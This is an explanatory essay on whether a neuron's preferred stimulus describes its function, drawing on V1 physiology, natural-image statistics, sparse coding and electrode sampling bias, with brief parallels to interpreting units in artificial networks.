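# Preferred stimuli and typical function: a critique from vision science and what it means for interpreting artificial networks

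## What is a preferred stimulus, and why did it come to stand for a neuron's function?

A neuron's preferred stimulus is the one that evokes its strongest response among those an experimenter has tested or searched through. Since the late 1950s, physiologists have used preferred stimuli to describe neurons in the visual system. For example, they call a cell that fires most to a vertical bar a "vertical cell" or a "vertical edge detector". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, describe the parts of those networks in much the same way. Some vision scientists think this practice is misleading, and their reasons may also apply to artificial networks.

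Most of the argument concerns the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Fibres from the retina run to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and other fibres run from there to V1 at the back of the head. According to the textbook chapter *Cortical Representation*, primate V1 has roughly 150 million neurons, while the relay has about one million. V1 in each half of the brain receives signals only from the opposite half of the visual field.

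### From the electrode to the name

An experimenter lowers a fine metal electrode into V1 until its tip picks up the spikes, or electrical pulses, of a single neuron. The experimenter then finds the neuron's receptive field, which is the region of visual space, and the pattern within it, that directly changes its firing. Next, they show a bar of light or a grating (a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes) there and count the spikes, repeating the presentation several times because the count varies from trial to trial. They then rotate the stimulus slightly and count again. A plot of the mean response against one property of the stimulus, here its orientation, is a tuning curve.

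Here is such a curve for an invented cell with realistic firing rates. With a blank screen it fires 2 spikes per second.

| Angle between the grating and 40° | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response (spikes per second) | 42 | 34 | 18 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The curve peaks at 40°, so the experimenter records that the cell "prefers 40°". That label leaves out the rest of the curve. If all orientations were equally common, half of them would be more than 45° from the peak and would leave the cell near its resting rate. Its average rate would be about 10 spikes per second, a quarter of the maximum.

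The label also depends on what the experimenter chose to vary. Written out, the preferred stimulus is

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} \bar r(s),$$

where $\bar r(s)$ is the mean response to stimulus $s$ and $S$ is the set of stimuli tried. A cell that would fire hardest to a curved line still has a best straight bar, and an experimenter with only straight bars will report that one. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, make a related point about tuning curves in general: one must usually guess first which feature a neuron encodes and then test the guess.

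### The feature detector

Two laboratories set the pattern in 1959. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. Earlier workers had mapped such fibres with small spots of light, but Lettvin's group used a magnet outside a grey hemisphere to move objects across its inner surface, which faced the frog's eye. They wanted to know what drove a fibre hardest and which changes to that stimulus made little difference to its response. They sorted the fibres into four main groups, which responded to sharp edges, small dark convex objects, moving edges and dimming.

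The convexity fibres became the most famous. A convexity fibre fired best when a dark object smaller than its receptive field entered it, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. The fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, but it fired well when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph. Lettvin and colleagues said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

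They claimed explicitly that a fibre measures how much a stimulus contains of the quality that excites the fibre most, and they named each fibre after that quality. They preferred the simplest statement of what each fibre seemed to detect because, they said, a moving pattern has too many independent variables for anyone to try all the combinations. The name "bug perceiver" also describes what the frog uses the fibre for, which the recordings did not show. The evidence for that use was that frogs leap at anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one. The group did not silence the fibres to see whether feeding stopped.

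Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, reported on forty-five cells in V1 of lightly anaesthetized cats, each observed for two to nine hours. One cell fired strongly to a vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, but not to the same slit turned horizontal or to a large spot covering the whole receptive field. The layout of the receptive field explained these responses. Light excited the cell in a narrow vertical strip and inhibited it in the regions on either side. A vertical slit fills the strip without touching the inhibitory regions, while a horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and a lot of those regions. Hubel and Wiesel drew modest conclusions about function. The layout of the regions seemed to determine which stimuli were most effective, and it might play a part in the perception of movement.

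In a larger study three years later, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) sorted 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex" ones. For a simple cell, a map of excitatory and inhibitory regions was usually enough to predict, at least qualitatively, the response to any shape. These cells were more sharply tuned than the invented one above. Rotating the stimulus by 5° to 10° usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. Complex cells often did not respond to small spots, and a well-oriented slit was effective almost anywhere in the field, so no map could predict their responses. Hubel and Wiesel therefore used trial and error, and described each complex cell by the stimuli that most effectively influenced its firing. They acknowledged that this could make the best stimulus seem more or less complicated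 than it was.

A wiring scheme reassured them. If a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions, it will tolerate shifts in the stimulus's position. They offered the scheme tentatively, but it had lasting appeal because it turned a catalogue of preferred stimuli into something like the steps of a computation, with spots combining into oriented slits and slits into oriented edges at any position.

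Horace Barlow, a British physiologist who had recorded from the frog's retina, turned this idea into a doctrine in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces the five "dogmas" he proposed. According to one, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as a word can symbolize. According to another, a high firing rate in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its "trigger feature" is present. This is a much stronger claim than any in the cat papers. On this view, a weak response means only less certainty about the same feature, so anyone who knows the feature can interpret every response the neuron gives.

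Barlow's first dogma was broader, and critics of preferred stimuli could accept much of it. He held that a functional understanding of the nervous system requires a description of how a cell responds to other cells and how it influences them. The vision theorist David Marr, whom Information Philosopher also quotes, objected that even this leaves out the computational theory, an account of what problem the system is solving.

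Outside Barlow's paper, the idea seems to have spread with little explicit defence. Dale Purves, a neuroscientist who took Hubel and Wiesel's course in the early 1970s, recalls that nobody there discussed feature detection as a goal of vision, and that the two appeared to assume receptive fields would eventually explain perception. *The Visual System and the Brain* makes plain that Purves later rejected this view, which may colour his recollection. But *A Brief History of the Feature Detector* (Martin, 1994) also treats the feature detector as the recurring theme of most work on sensory systems, and adds that the single-neuron doctrine had continued to captivate researchers despite strong competition from theories of neural networks.

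### The standard model of V1

There is a better argument for naming a neuron after its peak than convenience, and it comes from the model that physiologists built on these findings. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, draws this standard model as a linear filter, followed by normalization by neighbouring neurons and then a fixed output nonlinearity. In its common divisive form one can write it as

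$$L(t) = \sum_{x,y,\tau} K(x,y,\tau)\, I(x,y,t-\tau), \qquad r(t) = f\!\left(\frac{L(t)}{\sigma + N(t)}\right).$$

$I$ is the image, given as brightness relative to the background at position $(x,y)$ and time $t$. $K$ is the filter, a map of weights over space and recent delays $\tau$, positive where light excites the cell and negative where light inhibits it. Multiplying the image by the filter point by point and summing the products gives the linear response $L$. $N$ is the pooled activity of neighbouring neurons, and $\sigma$ is a positive constant that keeps the denominator above zero when the neighbours are silent. The function $f$ is zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, since a firing rate cannot be negative. The result $r$ is the neuron's firing rate.

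This version describes a simple cell. For complex cells, the model needs an extra stage, which *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* describes. It uses two filters with the same orientation and position, but with their stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to each other. The model squares the filters' outputs and adds them before normalizing. A complex cell responds about equally to a grating wherever the grating's stripes fall, so its "preferred stimulus" is a family of images.

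If we leave out the neighbours, the response is $r = f(L)$. Among images with the same total contrast energy (the sum of squared values), $L$ is largest for a scaled copy of $K$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The preferred stimulus is therefore the filter itself. As Virgili and Marre observe, any change orthogonal to that stimulus leaves the response unchanged. For a neuron of this kind, the preferred stimulus $K$ and the curve $f$ are enough to predict the response to every possible image, so the name "preferred stimulus" is fair.

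Normalization already spoils this a little. Suppose $L$ is 10, $\sigma$ is 2 and $N$ is 3, so that the ratio is 2. Add a pattern that is orthogonal to $K$ but excites the neighbours, raising $N$ to 8, and the ratio drops to 1. The match between image and filter has not changed at all, yet the drive to the cell has halved. Real neurons depart further. Filter-and-threshold models fail to generalize to natural scenes even in the retina, according to Virgili and Marre, and the filter one estimates changes with the stimuli one uses to estimate it. For V1, *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* reports that multi-layer networks predict responses to complex images significantly better than the classical models do. (A network trained in this way to stand in for recorded neurons goes by the name of digital twin.)

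### Three meanings of "function"

Much of the disagreement arises because "function" has at least three meanings in this literature. It can mean how a neuron's responses depend on stimuli, what someone who saw only the responses could infer about the stimulus, or what the neuron causes in other neurons and eventually in behaviour.

A neuron's preferred stimulus is the stimulus $s$ at which its mean response $\bar r(s)$ is highest, so it is a small fact about how the neuron's responses depend on stimuli.

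Inference needs more. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(r)},$$

so a reader of the responses has to know how the neuron responds to every stimulus, how much those responses vary, and how common each stimulus is. Take the invented cell again. A rate of 18 spikes per second fits a grating at 20°, a grating at 60°, and probably a faint grating at 40°. A rate of 42 points to something near 40°, provided that no untested stimulus, a moving corner say, does just as well. The peak is decent evidence about what strong firing indicates and poor evidence about everything below it.

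A neuron's downstream effects depend on its connections, which a tuning curve does not show. Two neurons with identical curves could do different jobs if one fed a centre that moves the eyes and the other fed the next visual area. A target cell might also respond to a fall in firing rather than a rise. Identifying these effects requires silencing the neuron or driving it artificially and watching what changes. Hubel and Wiesel themselves used evidence from a crude intervention of this sort. Most of their cells responded poorly to diffuse light, which suggested that V1 might not be mainly concerned with overall brightness. They noted that this fitted an older finding that cats keep some ability to tell brightness levels apart after surgeons remove V1 on both sides. The poor responses alone could not have settled the question. It is still reasonable to guess that a neuron's strongest firing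 has some of its largest effects, but that has to be tested separately.

### The artificial counterparts, and the objection

In an artificial network, a unit is one neuron, channel or learned feature, and its activation is a number that can be read exactly for any input. Interpretability researchers find a unit's preferred inputs in two main ways. Activation maximization starts from an arbitrary input, often random noise, computes which small change would raise the unit's activation most, makes that change, and repeats, usually with some penalty to keep the result recognizable. The other method runs a large dataset through the network and collects the top examples, the items that activate the unit most strongly. For a unit in a language model, these are snippets of text. Activation maximization can produce an image unlike any real photograph, whereas top examples are limited to what the dataset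 contains. In both cases, a person or another model examines these inputs and writes a label, which people then tend to treat as an account of what the unit does.

Critics of the practice question whether a neuron's preferred stimulus describes its function, though they do not deny that neurons have preferred stimuli or that careful experimenters can find them. A neuron contributes to vision through all of its firing under natural inputs, meaning the stimuli an animal meets in ordinary life, in the proportions it meets them. If near-maximal responses are a small part of that firing, a description based on the maximum covers only that part. Extending the description to the rest would be safe if the neuron were a filter followed by a threshold. But Olshausen and Field argue that models of this kind leave most of V1's activity unexplained, and the cells behind those models may have been the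 ones that were easiest to find and drive. Searching for the maximum cannot expose the error, because any neuron has a strongest response within a finite set of stimuli, whether or not it detects anything. Lettvin and colleagues had partly guarded against this by checking which changes to the stimulus did not affect the response, information that a list of preferred stimuli leaves out.

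## How often does natural viewing drive a neuron near its maximum?

The critics' complaint depends on how often ordinary images bring a V1 neuron close to its strongest response. Researchers can either calculate this for a model neuron, whose maximum follows from its equations, or count strong responses in recordings, where the "maximum" is only the largest response observed.

### A calculation with model neurons

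Iyer and Burge (2019) did the calculation in *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons*, using 99 calibrated photographs of grass, trees, streets, cars and buildings on and around the University of Texas campus in Austin. They took 312 random patches from each photograph, 30,888 in all, each 1.2° across (about the width of a little finger at arm's length). They converted each patch to contrast by subtracting its mean brightness and then dividing by that mean.

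Their model neurons follow the standard model up to the output nonlinearity, but leave that last step out. The filter is a Gabor, a patch of parallel stripes that fades towards its edges, which is the usual description of a simple cell's receptive field. Its orientation tuning is as broad as that of the median V1 cell. Iyer and Burge call the normalized output the response drive:

$$D = r_{\max}\,\frac{\sum_{x,y} K(x,y)\,I(x,y)}{N}.$$

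Here $K$ is the filter, scaled to unit length, $I$ is the contrast patch, and they set the maximum $r_{\max}$ to 1. They compared two versions of the normalizing term $N$. The broadband version is the total contrast in the patch, $\sqrt{\sum I^2}$, whatever its orientation or stripe width. The narrowband version counts mainly the contrast that the filter is tuned to:

$$N_{\text{narrow}} = \sum_{\omega} A_I(\omega)\,A_K(\omega),$$

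where $\omega$ runs over gratings of every orientation and stripe width, and $A_I$ and $A_K$ are the strengths of each grating in the patch and in the filter. With this version, the drive reaches 1 only if all the gratings within the filter's range line up in the patch exactly as they do in the filter. If they are all shifted by half a cycle, the drive is −1.

With narrowband normalization, the drives across natural patches were roughly Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 25% of the maximum. This held for both coarse and fine filters, as long as the normalization covered the same region as the filter. In a Gaussian distribution, about 1 patch in 14,000 would exceed 95% of the maximum, which is 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 44 would exceed half the maximum, which is two standard deviations above the mean.

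Those figures describe the drive, not the firing rate. Iyer and Burge suggest that a simple cell's rate is roughly the square of its drive, with negative drives set to zero, and that a complex cell adds two squared drives, as in the standard model. If we apply those rules to drives that follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, and treat the complex cell's two drives as independent, we get the following.

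| Quantity | Exceeds half its maximum | Comes within 5% of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Response drive | 1 patch in 44 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Firing rate, simple cell | 1 in 430 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Firing rate, complex cell | 1 in 55 | 1 in 2,000 |

Squaring makes strong responses rarer for a simple cell because it shrinks moderate drives more than large ones. Complex cells reach high rates more often because a whole family of images drives them strongly. If eye movements bring a new image patch to the cell about every 350 milliseconds, a simple cell would exceed half its maximum rate about once every two and a half minutes and come within 5% of its maximum about once every two hours.

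Under the same assumptions, responses above half the maximum account for about 5% of a simple cell's total firing and 9% of a complex cell's. If real neurons resemble these model neurons, the critics are right that near-maximal responses make up a small part of a neuron's firing.

The figure of 1 in 14,000 is the least reliable, because it depends on the far tail of the distribution. A perfect Gaussian would put only about two of the 30,888 patches above 0.95, and the real drive cannot exceed 1. The figure for half the maximum is safer in this respect, since about 700 patches should exceed that level. But both figures depend heavily on the choice of normalization. Broadband normalization gives a spread about two and a half times smaller and a more sharply peaked (Laplace) distribution, under which only about 1 patch in 2,400 would exceed half the maximum drive, instead of 1 in 44. Strong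 responses are uncommon either way, but how uncommon is uncertain by a factor of fifty or more. Iyer and Burge also tried adding two kinds of suppression to the narrowband version: suppression by other orientations, at the strength typical of V1, and a fairly realistic suppression from the surroundings. Both had only modest effects on the spread and shape of the distribution. The formula probably makes strong responses look too common, because it has no constant in its denominator. A very faint patch of the right shape therefore drives the model as hard as a high-contrast one, whereas real neurons respond less to faint patterns.

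These results come from model neurons built on the standard filter, so critics who think that filter explains little of V1 cannot easily rely on them. Recordings from real cells provide one partial check. Squared Gaussian drives should give firing rates that follow a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for simple cells and two for complex cells. Iyer and Burge found that these distributions fitted earlier recordings from cat V1 well, made while the cats watched films of natural scenes. But those recordings did not distinguish simple from complex cells, so nobody could check whether each type matched its own distribution.

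### Why the maximum drops out of the discrimination formula

Iyer and Burge also asked how well one neuron's response distinguishes two natural images. Suppose images $i$ and $j$ produce average drives $r_i$ and $r_j$, and the drive varies from trial to trial with standard deviation $\sigma_I$. The usual measure of discriminability is the gap between the averages in units of this noise:

$$d'_{ij} = \frac{|r_i - r_j|}{\sigma_I}.$$

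Now pick the two images at random. If drives across images are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, the difference between two of them is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_E$, and its average size is $2\sigma_E/\sqrt{\pi}$. So

$$E[d'] = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_I} \approx 1.13\,\frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_I}.$$

With a spread of 0.25 and noise of 0.1, for example, the average $d'$ is 2.8. What counts is how widely natural images spread the neuron's responses compared with its noise. It makes no difference which image would drive the neuron hardest, or whether the animal ever meets that image. (The maximum does have an indirect effect, because raising $r_{\max}$ stretches the whole range of drives, including $\sigma_E$.)

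This is a good argument that a neuron can be useful without ever reaching its peak, but it is weaker evidence about what V1 is for. Telling two random patches apart is a very simple task, as Iyer and Burge acknowledge, and animals need to do much more. The formula also applies to the drive before the output nonlinearity. A cell that sets all negative drives to zero cannot distinguish between the images that produced them, so another cell with the opposite preference would have to distinguish them.

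### What the surroundings do to a neuron's firing

Experimenters usually find a neuron's preferred stimulus by showing a small pattern on a blank background. Natural scenes also fill the area around the receptive field. Patterns there change the neuron's response to what is inside the field, even though they do not make the neuron fire by themselves.

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, measured this change in 61 V1 neurons of two awake macaques. The monkeys stared at a fixed point while a film played over the receptive field. The film imitated what the neuron would receive if the monkey's eyes moved freely over a photograph, with simulated fixations of about 350 milliseconds separated by quick jumps. It covered either the receptive field alone or an area two, three or four times as wide.

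For each neuron they calculated a lifetime sparseness, which is high if the neuron responds strongly to only a few of the stimuli it meets. With $r_i$ as the mean response to frame $i$ of $n$, it is

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum r_i\right)^2 \Big/ \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum r_i^2\right)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

A neuron that responds equally to every frame has a sparseness score of 0%, and one that responds to a single frame scores 100%. The average score rose from 41% with the smallest film to 52%, 61% and 62% as the film widened. In one cell it rose from 16% to 53%. Most of the change came from suppression. Across 36 cells, the surroundings significantly altered the response on 29% of frames, and they lowered it about four and a half times as often as they raised it. Part of the sparseness came from the burst of firing after each simulated eye movement. When Vinje and Gallant averaged over whole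 fixations, the scores were lower but still rose from 23% to 45%. In 11 neurons they also compared the films with real free viewing, which gave similar but slightly higher scores.

A neuron with a sparseness of 62% may still fire in every frame. A cell that fires 10 spikes in one frame out of four and 2 spikes in each of the others scores 57%. The squared-drive neurons described above, which are plain filters that detect nothing in particular, would score 83% if simple and 50% if complex. $S$ also doesn't show how close a neuron came to its maximum, since halving every response leaves the score unchanged. The suppression is more relevant here, because if the surroundings usually lower a neuron's response, then a peak found with an isolated pattern overstates what the same pattern would evoke in a natural scene.

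Other work supports this. In the V1 model in *Push-Pull Receptive Field Organization and Synaptic Depression*, natural images evoked 2.4 spikes per second, about a third of the rate for gratings. In mature mice, *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* compared a natural film shown around the receptive field with a scrambled version that had the same contrast and stripe widths but no contours. Both reduced firing, and the natural film made the neurons more selective. Natural structure may not be essential, though, since Vinje and Gallant found no significant difference in sparseness between responses to their natural films and responses to rapid sequences of gratings.

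Natural context can also raise a response. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, recorded from 36 complex and 14 simple cells in V1 of anaesthetized cats. They worked out each cell's preferred features from the natural patches that tended to precede its spikes. For each natural patch, they built a random-looking one with the same overall contrast and the same amount of the cell's feature. The complex cells they tested (24 features in 14 cells) responded more steeply to the feature in natural patches, whereas the standard model of complex cells predicts equal responses to both sets. Simple cells showed no difference. In further tests, they traced the effect to the way gratings line up to form edges in natural images. It did not come from natural images having relatively more contrast in broad stripes than random patterns do.

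A complex cell's response therefore depends on more than how much of its preferred feature a patch contains, so the calculation from the model may understate how strongly some natural patches drive these cells. It is unclear by how much, because Felsen and colleagues compared natural patches with random ones but did not measure how close either came to driving the cells to their maximum. They also excluded cells that averaged less than one spike per second, which are the most likely to respond only rarely.

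### Counting strong responses across a population

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made the most direct count in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*. They made neurons in layer 2 of V1, near the surface, produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires, and used a microscope to watch almost all the neurons in a square 0.85 millimetres wide. They showed two awake macaques 2,250 patches of natural scenes, each for one second and at least three times. They recorded 1,225 neurons in one animal and 982 in the other.

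Most neurons responded strongly to at least one image, but to very few. On average, a neuron exceeded half of its own peak for 11 of the 2,250 images (0.49%) in the first monkey and 9.3 (0.41%) in the second. An average image drove 6.0 of the first monkey's 1,225 neurons and 4.1 of the second's 982 above half of their peaks. As percentages, the averages per neuron and per image have to agree, apart from rounding, because both count the same pairs of neurons and images. Tang and colleagues nevertheless present this as lifetime and population sparseness occurring together.

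The "peak" here is the best response among 2,250 images, which may be well below the best possible response. We can allow for this by giving the model neurons the same test. The best of 2,250 random patches would typically lie about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean, and a squared-drive simple cell would then exceed half of that best response for about 0.8% of images. A complex cell would do so for nearly 2%. The monkey neurons did so for less than 0.5%, so they seem to be more selective than the narrowband model implies, though broadband normalization would lower the simple cell's figure to about 0.3%. Trial-to-trial noise may explain part of the gap, since with few repetitions one unusually strong response can inflate a neuron's apparent peak. But real selectivity probably matters too. One neuron responded best when the lower rim of a cat's eye fell on its receptive field, and tests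 with artificial shapes confirmed that it was selective for that curve.

In *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, Yoshida and Ohki (2020) found a similar pattern in mice. They showed 200 natural images to 14 anaesthetized mice and imaged 24 fields of view in V1, each containing a few hundred neurons. In a typical field, 85% of neurons responded to the images, but only 2.5% responded to any one image, which was sparser than a linear model of the same cells predicted. The neurons were not generally unresponsive, since a grating moving in a single direction activated 12.5% of them. The 2.5% is not comparable with Tang's 0.5%, because Yoshida and Ohki counted any statistically reliable response above a low threshold, and many of those responses would have been well below half the neuron's peak.

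So the recordings and the calculation agree reasonably well. For most of the neurons studied, few natural images evoke even half the maximum response, and very few come close to the maximum.

### The sparse-coding reply

A defender of preferred stimuli can accept all of this and say that rarity is just what one should expect. According to the theory of sparse coding, V1 describes each image with a few active neurons drawn from a very large set. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, themselves critics of the standard model, are its best-known proponents. In their version, the brain approximates an image $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, each with a strength $a_i$, and chooses the strengths that minimize

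$$\Big\| I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|.$$

The first term penalizes a poor match to the image. The second penalizes activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves more strengths at or near zero. A neuron in this scheme is quiet for most images, either because its pattern is absent or because other neurons already account for what is there.

It makes sense for a brain to work like this. Spikes use energy, and Tang and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of neurons in any brain area can be substantially active at once. V1 also has far more neurons than the relay that supplies it, so each one can specialize. Vinje and Gallant add that this kind of code is less redundant. In their recordings, the responses of different neurons became less alike as the film widened.

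On this view, a neuron's strong responses matter because they are rare. Suppose a neuron is either "on" or "off", and is on for 1 image in 200, which is about the rate Tang and colleagues found. Finding it on provides $-\log_2(1/200)$, or about 7.6 bits of information, while finding it off provides less than a hundredth of a bit. Even after weighting each state by how often it occurs, the "on" state supplies more than 80% of the information. Strong responses are rare for each neuron, but V1 has roughly 150 million neurons. If all of them behaved like those in Tang's sample, some 700,000 would be above half their peak at any moment.

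The rare spikes do not seem to be mostly noise, which supports the reply. Baudot, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, recorded from inside V1 neurons in cats. Natural images with simulated eye movements evoked few spikes, but the voltage changes that produced those spikes were very similar from one showing to the next.

There is also evidence that the strongest responses carry a lot of information. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder, a program that uses the neurons' activity to guess which of the 2,250 images the monkey saw. With all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. When they kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses to each image and set the rest to zero, accuracy was still 28% and 21%, about half as high. Removing only that 0.5% also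 cut accuracy by about half, and removing the top 5% cut it almost to zero.

But weaker responses also added information. To reach 99% of full accuracy, the decoder needed the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other. The strongest responses also seemed less informative when they were chosen by size relative to each neuron's own peak, since the decoder then needed the top 1.5% to reach half of full accuracy. Choosing them this way is arguably a fairer test of the preferred-stimulus view, which concerns each neuron's own maximum.

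Yoshida and Ohki argued more firmly for sparse coding. They reconstructed the images from the mouse neurons' activity and found that a small number of highly responsive neurons was enough, and that adding the remaining neurons made the reconstruction worse. The remaining neurons may still have carried information, because a decoder trained on limited data can get worse when it receives many weak and noisy inputs, even if some of them are informative. In both studies, the decoder shows what an outside observer could extract from the responses, but not whether later brain areas use them.

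So rarity alone does not refute the preferred-stimulus view. A smoke alarm is almost always silent, yet "it detects smoke" is the right description of it. An outdoor thermometer in Oslo might also reach its highest reading only once in several years, but "it detects 35°C" would be a bad description because its lower readings also carry information. The on/off calculation above treats every response below half the peak as "off", so it ignores any information in those weaker responses.

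The V1 neurons in these studies seem to fall in between. Tang's decoder got about half of its accuracy from a very small number of strong responses, which is more than one would expect if V1 neurons worked like thermometers, but it needed many weaker responses for the rest. The reply also depends on the neuron being usually quiet, so it barely applies to one whose firing rises and falls around a high baseline.

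## Were the recorded neurons typical of V1?

The classical account of V1 is based on neurons that experimenters found with a moving electrode and chose to record. If those neurons differ from the ones the electrode passed by, even a perfect description of them could misrepresent V1. Olshausen lists this biased sampling first among five problems with the standard view. Experimenters using electrodes are more likely to record neurons that have large spikes, respond to visual stimuli, or fire at high rates.

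### How an electrode selects its cells

The tip of the electrode sits outside the cells and picks up spikes from nearby neurons, mixed with background noise. The experimenter pushes it forward in tiny steps until one neuron's spikes stand out from the noise and from its neighbours' spikes. This favours large cells, which tend to produce larger signals. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compared electrodes with a microscope in mouse visual cortex. The electrodes picked up more neurons from layer 5, one of the deeper layers, because it contains large and very active cells.

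While advancing the electrode, the experimenter usually shows a search stimulus, such as a bar swept across the screen. They stop to study a neuron that responds to the bar, but may well move on from one that fires without responding to it, since there seems to be little to measure. The Allen Institute in Seattle likens early work of this kind to fishing expeditions. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* points out that once experimenters had found a neuron, they typically tuned their stimuli by hand to suit it.

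A search stimulus can produce the result it seems to discover. Imagine 100 neurons, of which 40 respond well to bars and 60 to something else. An experimenter who keeps nine in ten of the bar cells and two in ten of the others will have 36 bar cells and 12 others, and could report in good faith that three quarters of V1 responds well to bars. (Researchers who display only the most legible units of an artificial network make a similar selection.)

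Quiet neurons are the easiest to miss. A cell that fires once every ten seconds may not fire while the electrode tip is passing, and so goes undetected. Modern recordings can also miss quiet neurons, but at a later stage, when software called a spike sorter groups spikes by shape and assigns each group to one neuron. The sorter needs a fair number of spikes from a neuron to learn their shape.

### What a firing-rate threshold does to the sample

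Olshausen illustrates the loss of quiet cells with an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which many neurons fire slowly and a few fire fast. If the average rate across the whole population is $m$, the distribution of individual rates $r$ is

$$p(r) = \frac{1}{m}\,e^{-r/m}.$$

Now suppose that the electrode detects every neuron whose rate is above a threshold $t$ and none below it. The fraction of neurons seen is

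$$\int_t^\infty p(r)\,dr = e^{-t/m},$$

and the average rate of those neurons is

$$\frac{\int_t^\infty r\,p(r)\,dr}{e^{-t/m}} = m + t.$$

If the true average rate $m$ and the detection threshold $t$ are both 1 spike per second, the experimenter detects $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the neurons and measures an average rate of 2 spikes per second, double the true one. Multiplying the fraction of neurons detected by their average rate and dividing by $m$ gives the share of all spikes that come from them, $(1 + t/m)\,e^{-t/m}$.

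| True average (spikes per second) | Threshold | Neurons seen | Measured average | Share of all spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 1.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 74% |
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 1 | 78% | 5 | 97% |
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 8 | 74% |

The experimenter would have trouble noticing the loss. The part of an exponential distribution above any threshold has the same shape as the whole, shifted upwards, so a histogram of the recorded rates looks like a complete population of somewhat more active cells. Subtracting the threshold from the measured average would recover $m$, but only if the rates are exponential. Extra, nearly silent neurons below the threshold would not show up in the data.

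Defenders of the classical sample can reasonably reply that, as the last column shows, when the electrode picks up 37% of the neurons, those neurons produce 74% of the spikes, and spikes are what V1 sends to the rest of the brain. This reply assumes that a spike from a quiet neuron matters no more than a spike from a busy one. Under sparse coding, however, a neuron's rare spikes are especially informative. NYU Langone also reports rodent experiments in which some of the least active cells during a task may have been the most important for doing it correctly. But those cells were active enough for probes to record them, and one of the two regions studied was at the front of the cortex, far from V1.

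### How many neurons did the electrodes miss?

Olshausen and Field estimate that physiologists missed 5 to 10% of V1 neurons because their spikes were too small, another 5 to 10% because they seemed unresponsive, and 50 to 60% because they fired too slowly. If these groups did not overlap at all, the losses would add up to between 60 and 80%, leaving 20 to 40% of neurons. If the three causes acted independently, 32 to 45% would remain. Olshausen settles on 40% as adequately sampled and calls that figure generous. (It is one of the two numbers behind the "other 85%" in the title.)

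The estimate depends mostly on how many neurons were missed because of their low firing rates. In the threshold model, missing 50 to 60% of neurons requires a threshold of about 0.7 to 0.9 times the population's average rate. Olshausen plots distributions with averages of 1 and 4 spikes per second. With an average of 1, the threshold would be a little under 1 spike per second, which seems plausible for someone listening for cells as the electrode moves. With an average of 4, the threshold would be about 3 or more, and it is hard to believe that physiologists routinely overlooked neurons firing twice a second. The estimate is therefore much more credible if V1 neurons average about 1 spike per second than if they average about 4.

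We cannot tell from the recorded firing rates how many neurons were missed. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, found a median of 4.1 spikes per second when they flashed natural scenes to anaesthetized ferrets. Suppose that rates are exponentially distributed across neurons and that recordings miss every neuron firing below 1 spike per second. The true average would then be about 4.5, and only a fifth of the neurons would be missing. If the threshold were 2 spikes per second, the true average would be about 3, and nearly half would be missing. A better estimate requires a method that can detect neurons that hardly fire.

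### Silent neurons

Two methods can find a neuron even when it isn't firing. A glass pipette detects a cell by touch when pressed against it. Calcium imaging, the glowing-protein method that Tang and colleagues used in monkeys, tracks the calcium that enters an active neuron, but the cell is often visible under the microscope even when idle. With these and other methods, neuroscientists have found cells in many brain areas that fire rarely or only in response to very specific stimuli. Some call them "dark neurons", by analogy with dark matter. Olshausen's examples of extremely sparse firing include the insect brain, the zebra finch's song system, the rabbit's motor cortex and the human temporal lobe.

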